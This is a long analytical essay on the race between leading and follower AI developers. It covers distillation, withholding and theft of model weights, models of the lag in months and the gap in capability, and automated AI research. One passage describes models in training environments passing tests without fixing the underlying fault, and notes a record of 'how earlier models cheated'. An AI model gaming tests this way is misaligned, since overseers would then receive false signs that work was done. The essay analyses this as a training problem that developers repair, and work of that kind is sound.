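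Critics of the bill think it defines distillation too broadly. He Yingchen (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* ("US bill against AI model theft raises fears for innovation"), reports their objection that the bill relies on violations of terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. The critics would limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each company it lists, rather than simply repeat the AI developers' accusations.

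Sanctions might not cut off access either. The Entity List, the main American export blacklist, restricts what companies may sell to those on it. But the Commerce Department does not treat answering requests over the internet as an export that the list controls, so CNAS warns that American companies might still be free to serve listed customers. Zhipu AI is on the list and still built GLM-5.3. CNAS recommends an emergency presidential order to prohibit serving listed companies. An order would make it illegal to serve them openly, but it might not stop a follower that hides its identity behind a reseller's account. The law could do more against the resellers, at least in countries willing to cooperate.

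The bill is aimed at "entities of concern", not American followers, so a company such as xAI or Meta would face only the leader's terms of service and technical defences.

### Models that leaders have kept back

Keeping a model private prevents followers from collecting its outputs, as long as nobody with access passes them on. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. According to a joint congressional report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the model was considered too dangerous for general release. Yet five months later, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 was about as good at building cyberattack tools, so the committee concluded that it was no longer safe to assume Chinese models were six months behind in cybersecurity.

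Anthropic says that Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models during development. Mythos Preview was not on sale, so Zhipu probably learned from models that were. If so, withholding Mythos Preview still left Zhipu with models good enough to distill. In June, CNAS named OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on sale, alongside Mythos as a model whose cyber capabilities Chinese developers might replicate.

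A company can also withhold a single ability. Anthropic sells its Fable models with safeguards that greatly reduce their usefulness for harmful cyber tasks. A follower can still collect examples of code the models write, but will find it much harder to get examples of cyberattacks from them.

The American government has restricted models too. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order from the same month asks companies only for voluntary access to their best models, up to 30 days before release, but Lawfare considers the result a licensing system in practice.

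A 19-day withdrawal is too short for us to learn much about how followers cope without a teacher model. Those that had already collected outputs from Anthropic's models could keep training on them. Restricting a model before its release is more effective, because followers then have no outputs to collect.

OpenAI has published results from a model that is strong in mathematics without releasing the model. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts by the model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Followers can train on the manuscripts, but 722 is a small dataset. Followers also cannot see the reasoning that led to the proofs or ask the model their own questions.

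### How far ahead are the internal models?

Outsiders have only scattered evidence of how long leaders use a model before selling it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the model's system card, and released it seven months later. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Alexander Wei, one of the researchers, said the company would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

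These examples suggest a delay of months, but they measure different things. OpenAI spent much of the GPT-4 delay testing and adjusting a finished model. The mathematics model was a research prototype, which can be ahead in one subject but too slow, expensive or unreliable to sell. Competition may also have shortened the usual delay since 2022. A single figure for how far internal models are ahead of released ones would therefore be misleading.

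The delay matters because of its effect on the measured lag. Followers also have models that they have not yet released, so

true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose the public lag is three months, as Raschka found for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December. If the leader takes four months to release a finished model and the follower takes one, the true lag is six months. If both take two months, the true lag is also three months. Outsiders know neither delay, and the uncertainty could be as large as the lag itself.

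### What followers can still learn

When a leader withholds a model, followers cannot train their own models on its outputs. They also cannot use it as a research assistant, as Anthropic says Alibaba did with Claude, or test it to find out what it does well. Their other sources of knowledge stay at least partly open.

| What a follower might obtain | From a guarded model on sale | From a withheld model |
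|---|---|---|
| Answers and visible actions | Yes, through resellers if necessary | No, unless a partner leaks them |
| Reasoning traces | In small amounts | No, unless a partner leaks them |
| Help with its own research | Yes | No |
| Methods, from papers and former staff | Yes | Yes, if the leader has not kept them secret |
| The model's weights | Only by theft | Only by theft |
| Knowledge that an ability is possible | Yes | Yes, if the leader announces it |

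Methods are the hardest thing to contain. Toner observes that a valuable training secret may fit in a single sentence, and this is equally true when nobody outside the company has used the model. A leader can publish less, but its researchers must know the methods to do their work, and some of them will move to rivals. Secrecy inside the company would reduce this risk but slow its research, because people could no longer build freely on one another's results.

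If the company trained its public models on the private model's outputs, they may also have some of the private model's capabilities. A follower that distils a public model then gains some of those capabilities indirectly, after a delay and with some lost at each step.

Stealing the weights would bypass all these limits. The thief would have the complete model, including abilities that the leader blocks for customers, and could generate any amount of training data from it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building. CNAS notes that American companies have invested heavily in cybersecurity and in programmes to detect disloyal employees, and that distillation is attractive partly because it avoids these defences.

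Because model weights are such large files, leaders can make them harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was doing this. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and a model of that size takes up 2.8 terabytes if each parameter is stored in one byte. Copying it would take about six hours at one gigabit per second, but more than eight months at a thousandth of that speed. The limit works best if the weights are in few places, and a withheld model can run on fewer machines than one that serves millions of customers. But a withheld model is also a more attractive target, because followers have no other way to use it.

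Stealing the leader's model would not be enough to match the leader. The thief would need enough chips to run it, and the leader would already be working on the next model. The faster the leader is improving, the more that head start matters.

Followers also learn from a leader's announcements that something can be done. OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, but every other laboratory could learn from the announcement that training models to reason worked well. DeepSeek matched o1-preview on several tests 130 days later. Followers can likewise learn from OpenAI's mathematics papers that AI can now do this kind of research, so they can spend money on it with less fear of failure. A leader could avoid this only by keeping the achievement secret as well as the model, but it would then give up the publicity that attracts investors and researchers.

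### The price of withholding

The simplest reason to release a model is that customers pay for it. Leaders need enormous sums for chips, and a company that earns less than its rivals may have fewer chips for its next model. It can borrow or raise money from investors instead, but lenders and investors will eventually want sales. While a company withholds a model, its customers also get used to rivals' products, and some will not come back when the model goes on sale.

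A company that blocks distillers loses only their business, rather than all the revenue it would lose by withholding the model from everyone. So a leader that mainly wants to protect its lead should try guarding the model first, and withhold it only if the defences fail or the model is too dangerous to sell.

Rivals also limit what a leader gains by waiting. Suppose it withholds a model for w months, and a rival starts selling an equally good one after d months. Followers then lack a teacher of that quality for

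min(w, d)

months. If d is two, withholding the model for a year denies them a teacher for only two months, while the company loses sales for all twelve. On the Intelligence Index in December, the three leading companies' best models were only three points apart, so d is probably short for general ability. It could be much longer for a specialised ability that only one company has developed.

Customers can also turn to the followers. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses, from start-ups to some of the largest companies, are already adopting Chinese open-weight models. These models are cheap, easy to adapt, and perform almost as well as the leaders' models. If the leaders sold only older models, more businesses would probably switch, and Chinese developers would have more money to spend on catching up.

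Governments could remove part of this problem. A company that withholds a model alone loses customers to its American rivals. If the US government restricts all of them, none gains on the others, and followers lose all American models to distill from at once. The restrictions of June 2026 show that the government can act quickly, but also that such restrictions are hard to keep up, since Anthropic's models were back within three weeks. With any longer restriction, American companies would lose foreign markets to Chinese developers, unless their governments agreed to similar limits.

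These pressures make it unlikely that the leaders will withhold general-purpose models for a year or more under present conditions. They are much more likely to delay a release by weeks or a few months, or to keep back a model with one dangerous or valuable ability, as with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's mathematics model. Such delays would sometimes prevent followers from distilling a new model for about as long as they usually take to catch up.

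### When a model is worth more as a researcher

The balance could change if models become very good at AI research. A company can run many copies of a model at once, some serving customers and others doing research, but it has to choose how to use each chip. Suppose an hour on a chip earns r dollars in profit when the model serves customers, and produces research worth v dollars when the model works on its successor. The company should move chips from customers to research as long as v is greater than r.

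At present r is high, and the company can also use the money to buy more chips. If v rose well above r, the company could first raise its prices, which would reduce demand and free chips for research. Followers could still buy examples, and price alone would do little to stop them. The 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to distil R1 would cost $40,000 at $10 per million tokens and $4 million at $1,000 per million, and a large company could pay either amount.

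A leader would therefore need a further reason to stop selling entirely. It would have one if it believed that a few months' head start was worth more than the lost revenue, for instance because each new model would help it build the next one sooner. This belief would be enough, whether or not automated research actually gives the leader that advantage. Investors who shared the belief might pay for the chips, and the leader would then no longer need to release models for revenue.

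Even then, the company would probably keep selling some model. It could train a smaller one on the private model's outputs and sell that, which would bring in revenue while leaving followers only the weaker model to distill. The market would look much as it does today, with regular releases and followers a few months behind them. Outsiders couldn't tell from the releases alone how far ahead the private model was.

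## Does a constant lag in months mean a constant gap in capability?

No, the gap widens as AI progress speeds up, because the leader gains more in each month of the lag. Suppose better algorithms and data triple the efficiency of AI software every year, so that each year a developer needs a third as much computing power to train an equally able model. The leader's software is then 3^0.5 ≈ 1.7 times as efficient as that of a follower six months behind. If progress is three times as fast, the same six-month lag makes the leader's software 3^1.5 ≈ 5.2 times as efficient as the follower's.

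Nobody knows the present rate well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts its best guess at tenfold, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computing power needed to match an earlier model's ability falls 60-fold a year, though its method involves subjective weights.

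| Yearly gain in efficiency | Ratio at a six-month lag | Same lag, progress three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 3× | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| 6× | 2.4 | 15 |
| 10× | 3.2 | 32 |
| 60× | 7.7 | 465 |

This arithmetic assumes the lag is constant. Whether a follower stays six months behind when the leader speeds up depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from copying, how fast it copies and how soon it gets something to copy.

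### A small model of copying

A simple model, built here as an illustration and not fitted to data, separates these causes. Let A be the efficiency of the leader's software and B that of the follower's. The leader's level grows at a rate a per year, where a = ln 3 means that it triples. The follower's level grows at a rate b from its own research, and copying adds more the further the follower is behind P, the best public model. P is the level the leader had reached w years earlier:

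d ln A/dt = a

d ln B/dt = b + δ ln(P/B), where P(t) = A(t − w)

The constant δ is the speed of copying. If δ were 1 per year and the public model never improved, copying alone would close about 63 per cent of the logarithmic gap to that model in a year.

Because the leader grows steadily, ln P = ln A − aw. Subtracting the follower's growth from the leader's gives the change in the gap:

d ln(A/B)/dt = a − b − δ[ln(A/B) − aw]

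The gap stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

ln(A/B) = (a − b)/δ + aw

The leader covers a distance of a each year, so dividing by a turns the gap into a lag in years:

lag = (1 − b/a)/δ + w

The fraction 1 − b/a is the share of the leader's pace that the follower can't match through its own research. The follower has to make up that share by copying, which brings in more only when the follower is further behind. If copying is slow, the follower therefore falls far behind before it can keep pace. The last term, w, is how long the leader keeps each model private.

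In a starting case, a = ln 3, the follower's own research runs at half the leader's pace (b = a/2), δ = 1 and w = 0.25 (three months). The true lag is then nine months, but the lag measured from release dates would be only six months, which is within the range of published estimates.

| Case | True lag | Lag behind public models | Leader's efficiency ÷ follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 9 months | 6 months | 2.3 |
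| Leader twice as fast | 12 months | 9 months | 9 |
| Leader and follower's own research both twice as fast | 9 months | 6 months | 5.2 |
| Leader twice as fast, copying half as fast | 21 months | 18 months | 47 |
| Leader twice as fast, models private for a year | 21 months | 9 months | 47 |
| Both gain the same extra speed, ln 3 a year | 6 months | 3 months | 3 |

When both sides double their speed, the lag stays the same and the ratio more than doubles. When only the leader doubles its speed, the lag grows by just three months, because the follower now has better models to copy. As a alone rises, b/a shrinks towards zero and the lag approaches a limit of 1/δ + w, which is 15 months with these numbers, but the ratio grows without limit. So followers could stay about a year behind indefinitely, as one side of the debate expects, while the leader's capability lead kept growing, as the other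 side expects.

In these examples, slower copying and longer withholding have the same effect on the true lag, but outsiders see different gaps. Followers appear 18 months behind the public models when copying is slower, but only nine months behind when the leader withholds its models for longer.

The table shows only where each case eventually settles. Suppose the leader alone doubles its speed. For the first three months the follower's progress doesn't change, because the models on sale date from before the speed-up. After eight months the follower is only about eight months behind, slightly less than at the start, because newer models are helping it through levels the leader passed at the old, slower pace. But the leader is now 4.4 times as efficient as the follower, up from 2.3. After two years the lag is 11 months and the ratio is 7.4. An observer who tracked only the lag would at first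 think the follower was gaining.

The last row of the table corresponds to an argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, which retracts part of its author's earlier case for decisive strategic advantage. The essay argues that the earlier case confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time. If every project keeps its discoveries to itself, the projects are like identical cars accelerating up a ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. If the leading project instead gets 90 per cent of its new ideas from discoveries open to everyone, faster progress slightly extends its lead in ideas but greatly shortens its lead in time.

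The lag may therefore stay constant or change, depending on whether the extra speed is limited to the leader, arises separately at each developer or comes from a common pool of research.

### How published models compare

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a very similar equation to study a possible pause in AI development. In that model, copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month, and the gap settles at the difference between the leader's speed and the follower's own speed, divided by that share. This is the result above with w = 0, except that Gan measures the gap on a capability index.

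Gan chose the copying speed to fit two targets, that the follower lags by six months and that it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. In the version with constant speeds, these targets imply that copying supplies 80 per cent of the follower's progress. That share would be 94 per cent with a four-month lag and 58 per cent with an eight-month lag. The targets are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these percentages are not measurements.

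The lag in months may reveal little about the gap in capability. For Gan's 80 per cent follower, with no withholding and a leader whose efficiency triples yearly, the formula above gives a lag of six months and a ratio of 1.7 between the leader's efficiency and the follower's. Doubling only the leader's speed lengthens the lag to just under seven months but raises the ratio to 3.5. The more a follower relies on copying, the less its lag responds to the leader's pace.

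All of this assumes that copying keeps getting more productive as the gap widens. Economists have studied the opposite possibility in work on how technology spreads between countries. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compare two versions. In the older one, which Nelson and Phelps proposed in 1966, every follower eventually grows as fast as the leader, however far behind it settles. In the other, copying gets harder with distance:

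d ln B/dt = b + c(1 − B/A)

Copying now adds at most c to the follower's growth. If a is greater than b + c, the follower keeps falling further behind, and the ratio of its level to the leader's approaches zero.

With c = 1 and the starting value of b, the follower can keep pace with a leader that improves up to about 4.7-fold a year. That includes a leader that triples its efficiency each year, but not one that improves ninefold. Even if the follower's own research also doubles in speed, it still falls behind by about 10 per cent a year in the long run. The same doubling left the lag at nine months in the first model, but in this one it leaves the follower unable to keep up.

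Benhabib and Spiegel fitted both versions to productivity growth in 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, and the second fitted better. It identified 27 countries whose people had too little schooling to keep pace with the United States, and 22 of them did fall further behind. AI developers have well-educated staff, but Busbridge and colleagues' capacity gap, in which a student model learns less from a teacher that is too far above it, could have a similar effect. A follower could avoid this gap by learning from a weaker model, but it would then be copying an older one.

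There is also little direct evidence of how strong the copying term is. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) tested whether a developer's next model is better at a task when its rivals' best models are better at it, controlling for the developer's previous model's performance. The estimated effect was −0.078 with a standard error of 0.116, so the true effect could be zero or modestly positive. Developers did improve most where they were behind, but this was more closely related to their own weakness than to their rivals' strength. One explanation is that early gains in a subject are easier than later ones.

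The result is evidence against a large, immediate effect of copying on particular skills. It is weaker evidence about copying in general, because the regression removes any change shared by all developers in the same quarter, including any gains from a better public model that helped every follower at once.

### When growth itself accelerates

So far the leader has moved at a steady rate, if sometimes a higher one. In a software intelligence explosion the rate would keep rising. The simplest description is

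dA/dt = kA^(1+ρ)

with k and ρ positive. The growth rate is kA^ρ, so it rises with the level already reached. Solving the equation gives

A = [ρk(T − t)]^(−1/ρ)

which becomes infinite at a finite date T. A follower with a fixed lag L has the level that the leader had at t − L, so the ratio between them is

A/B = [(T − t + L)/(T − t)]^(1/ρ)

As t approaches T, the denominator goes to zero and the numerator goes to L. The ratio then grows without bound, however short the lag is. With ρ = 0.5, which means that the growth rate doubles whenever the level quadruples, the numbers are:

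| Time left before T | Ratio at a nine-month lag | Ratio at a three-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 months | 16 | 4 |
| 1 month | 100 | 16 |

A three-month lag would be a very good result for a follower, since Epoch AI uses that figure for the length of a new training run alone. But a month before T, such a follower would still be 16 times behind.

Real software can't become infinitely efficient, and several things would slow the leader before it reached the limit. One is that training runs and experiments contain steps that must wait for earlier ones, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A million AI researchers are also useful only if they can divide the work without repeating it. If the tools for working in parallel improve slowly, automation might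 raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it indefinitely.

Tasks that AI still can't do may also slow progress. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argue that growth may depend less on what people do well than on essential tasks that are hard to improve. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies this idea to AI research. With fixed hardware and staff, progress keeps accelerating only if AI becomes efficient fast enough and also takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough. In Tadepalli's central estimate, doubling all the research done so far makes AI 2.1 times as efficient; below 2, growth would fade. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability, but the result does mean that the date T may not exist.

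According to Epoch AI, some algorithmic improvements help mainly in large training runs. In one set of experiments, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A leader whose hardware had stopped growing would lose this source of gains.

Physical limits would eventually stop the process. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that efficiency could still rise by 6 to 16 powers of ten after AI can do all of AI research. A leader that reached the ceiling would stop, and a follower with a constant lag of nine months would reach it nine months later. The ratio would therefore rise to a peak and then fall back to one. This doesn't settle how much the leader could do before the follower caught up.

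The ratio could become very large well before any ceiling. Forethought puts the chance that such an explosion would compress at least three years of AI progress into one at about 60 per cent, and the chance of at least ten years at about 20 per cent. These are years of total progress, including growth in hardware. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts total progress at roughly tenfold a year. If progress were spread evenly over the compressed year, a six-month lag would mean a ratio of about 32 with three years of progress and 100,000 with ten.

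### What an efficiency ratio leaves out

The copying model covers only software, but followers also have fewer chips. If a follower gets all of the leader's software immediately but has a tenth of its computing power, and that computing power doesn't grow, it can match the leader's current model once software is ten times as efficient. That takes about 25 months if efficiency triples each year, 12 months if it rises tenfold and less than seven at MIRI's 60-fold rate. In this case, faster progress shortens the lag, while the ratio in computing power stays at ten. If a follower is behind in both software and hardware, both effects apply and its lag could grow or shrink.

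The model also holds each developer's speed constant, although ideas generally get harder to find. This should slow the leader first, because it is working on harder problems, and so narrow the gap. The leader may make up for this if it has more AI researchers to put on those problems.

A fivefold advantage in efficiency lets a developer run five times as many copies of a model on the same chips, but the extra copies do not help with a problem that none of them can solve. Tadepalli similarly doubts that any number of first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. A follower could also offset a fivefold disadvantage by using five times as many chips, if it could get them.

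Very large ratios are different because they would probably bring better models as well as more copies. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold gain in effective computing power might mean 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. No follower could buy enough chips to offset that gain.

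## Does automated research favour the leader or the followers?

Automated research probably favours the leader, because the leader has the best model to do research with and usually the most chips to run it on. When the leader sells access to that model, followers can use it for their own research too. The size of the leader's advantage depends on how much AI speeds up research and how much a shortage of chips limits that speedup.

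### How much AI has sped up research

The closest outside look is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

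METR's main measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

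METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, although other factors probably mattered in late 2025. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

Readers can't check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it apparently believes that rivals could gain just from knowing how its research is going.

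The speed-up is also hard to see in public releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's released models alone would be consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. The continuing acceleration appears only when the chart includes the internal models.

Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is roughly a doubling of the fastest earlier pace that AI could plausibly have caused. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) more cautiously calls it plausible that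 Anthropic's mid-July models had passed an early warning threshold.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes how much of the acceleration METR attributes to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Counting those chips separately brings AI's share below half. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but that doesn't include the compute used for experiments.

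It is also unclear how general the acceleration is. Epoch AI found it on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR's estimate likewise covers well-specified tasks. These are the abilities that matter most for AI research, so even a narrow acceleration could affect the race between developers.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much AI research is done by AI systems. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development in August (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

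OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

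OpenAI's researchers are also using far more AI. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily use rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. By October it was $2,400 at list prices. Willison's best guess is that the summer jump came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, OpenAI's researchers were using it before any follower could.

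Spending shows that researchers find the models useful, but not how much faster the research goes. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI made this point in a September interview with Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*. Denain, speaking six weeks before METR's report came out, did not think the companies' published figures were strong evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration was close.

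### From faster researchers to faster progress

Cotra argues that researchers have to speed up by much more than two times to double the pace of AI progress. A model's capability depends on training compute as well as software, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve two to three times as fast. Software progress needs experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and the chips for experiments don't increase, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

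A tenfold speed-up in this sense means that everyone at the company does everything ten times faster, including reading, thinking and meetings, which is different from having ten times as many staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which considered an earlier claim, judged even a fourfold speed-up of this kind very unlikely.

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that this makes a more than twofold speed-up plausible. If engineers once spent half their time on work other than coding, and that work was a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could only have doubled their output, which is far less than the eightfold rise. But companies may write more code of less value when code takes less effort to produce, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree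 with his conclusion.

Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that makes the role of chips explicit:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A company needs 2^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.5 times as much labour to double its software progress if its research compute stays fixed. If it also doubles its research compute, it needs only twice as much labour. A leader with plenty of chips therefore gets more from the same AI assistance than a follower with few.

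### Why the leader might pull away

Better models make research more productive. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has raised research productivity by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Open-weight models trailed by 8 points on average in early 2026. At that rate, the leader's research would be about twice as productive (e^(0.09 × 8) ≈ 2.1) as that of an equally equipped follower that had only open-weight models to help it.

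A lag of the same number of months can become a bigger disadvantage as models take over more of the research. In August, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research. A follower six months behind would have been where Anthropic was in February, when the share was below 1 per cent. A year earlier, a six-month lag would have made almost no difference to this share.

The leader can also keep much of its models' output private. Suppose it wants a model that can find faults in large scientific programs. It has its current model build 50,000 practice environments, each with a broken program and a set of tests. Other copies of the model attempt the tasks, and in some environments they pass the tests without fixing the fault. The company repairs those tests, discards tasks that are too easy and trains the next model on the rest.

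A customer of the finished model sees only that it can find faults. A follower can train on thousands of the model's answers, but those answers don't include the environments, the repaired tests or the record of how earlier models cheated. The follower needs all of these for its own reinforcement learning, and has to make them itself or have another model do so. The leader already has them and can reuse them all for its next model.

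Research agents also produce records of their experiments, including the failures. A leader could train its next model on these records to make it better at research. Customers don't ask for such records, so followers could get them only through a leak or by running similar experiments.

Having more chips increases these advantages, because a company can run more experiments and use more copies of the best model to conduct them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that a "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead. More chips help a company find better algorithms, and those algorithms get more out of every chip. Anthropic expects this feedback loop to strengthen as models do more of the research.

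Anthropic says in the paper that America could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightened its chip controls and stopped both distillation and Chinese companies' use of American models for research. The company would gain commercially from these policies, and the figure is what it hopes they would achieve. The paper includes no calculation that would let readers separate the effect of compounding from that of the controls.

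### Why followers might keep pace

The leader's research should slow first because ideas get harder to find. In Cunningham and colleagues' central calibration, a developer whose software is twice as efficient as a rival's needs twice the research effort to improve at the same rate.

Followers can also automate their own research, which is easier than the leader's. An open-weight model that matches the leader's model of six months ago can do roughly the work the leader's model did then. It can write experiments, build training environments and test possible explanations for a rival's results. Anyone can run it without a reseller, and no company can withdraw it.

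Knowing that an approach works also reduces the number of experiments a follower needs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If a follower needed only a third of that work because it knew which approach to take, it could reach the same result with 40 per cent of the compute. The heavy spending on experiments at MiniMax and Zhipu AI suggests that the real saving is smaller, or that they use what they save to run other experiments.

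The leader's model may be the follower's best research tool. Suppose the leader uses each model to build the next for three generations, paying for the research each time. If it then sells access to the third model, a follower can use it to build a fourth without having paid for the first two. The leader's self-improvement then does not secure its lead, because followers can buy the tool that gives the advantage. In the scenario Anthropic wants to avoid, continued access to American models for AI research helps Chinese laboratories approach parity.

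The leader can prevent this by keeping its strongest model for internal use, or it can sell the model but limit how much outsiders use it. Limits might work better against research than against distillation, because research needs much more output. A laboratory of 1,000 researchers who each used $2,400 of AI a day would spend $2.4 million a day, which buys 240 billion tokens at an assumed $10 per million. At that rate, it would take just over three days to use the 755 billion tokens that, by the earlier estimate, Alibaba's campaign against Claude used in three months.

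A follower would struggle to hide use on that scale behind resellers. But it could manage with much less use by giving routine work to an open-weight model and saving the leader's model for the hardest problems. It also wouldn't need to extract hidden reasoning, so the defences that Anthropic and OpenAI built this autumn would do little to stop it. A Chinese engineer who accessed the model through a reseller to fix training code might look to either company like any other programmer.

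So far, the public lag has not grown as Anthropic has sped up. METR dates the acceleration from October 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, released a year later, was only 64 days behind the best public model. This fits the view that followers benefit from the leader's progress, but it is weak evidence against a growing lead because it leaves out withheld models.

### Chips as the deciding input

A developer needs chips to test ideas, to train models that use those ideas and, increasingly, to run AI systems that do research. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In the past, a follower short of chips could run fewer experiments but could still hire good researchers. If AI does most of the research, a shortage of chips also limits how many researchers the follower has.

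Under Greenblatt's formula, a follower with an eleventh of the leader's research compute and the same amount of labour would make software progress at 11^(−0.45) ≈ 34 per cent of the leader's pace, if both were working on equally hard problems. If AI supplied all the labour, and the follower also had an eleventh as much of that, its pace would fall to 9 per cent of the leader's. Automation would then cut the follower's relative pace by almost three quarters, even though its shortage of chips was the same.

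The elevenfold figure comes from a study that Anthropic cites, and is an estimate of America's compute advantage over China's AI sector if America tightened its controls. Another analysis in the same paper compares the two countries' main chip designers. It projects that Huawei's output will be 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, measured by total processing performance. Google and Amazon also make chips for American laboratories.

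China's AI companies have more compute than Huawei's output suggests, because they also use American chips. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, according to the Financial Times. American export law covers the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet. If these routes stay open, the true ratio may be well below eleven.

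Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. If America's and China's supplies both grew at that rate, China, which starts with an eleventh of America's computing power, would reach America's present level in two years. America would still have eleven times as much as China by then.

Distillation partly offsets this shortage, but Anthropic argues that laboratories need a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively, so limits on chips would also make copying harder.

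American followers such as Meta, Amazon and xAI can buy advanced chips legally, so they mainly lack the leader's model and methods. How much this holds them back depends on whether better AI labour can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

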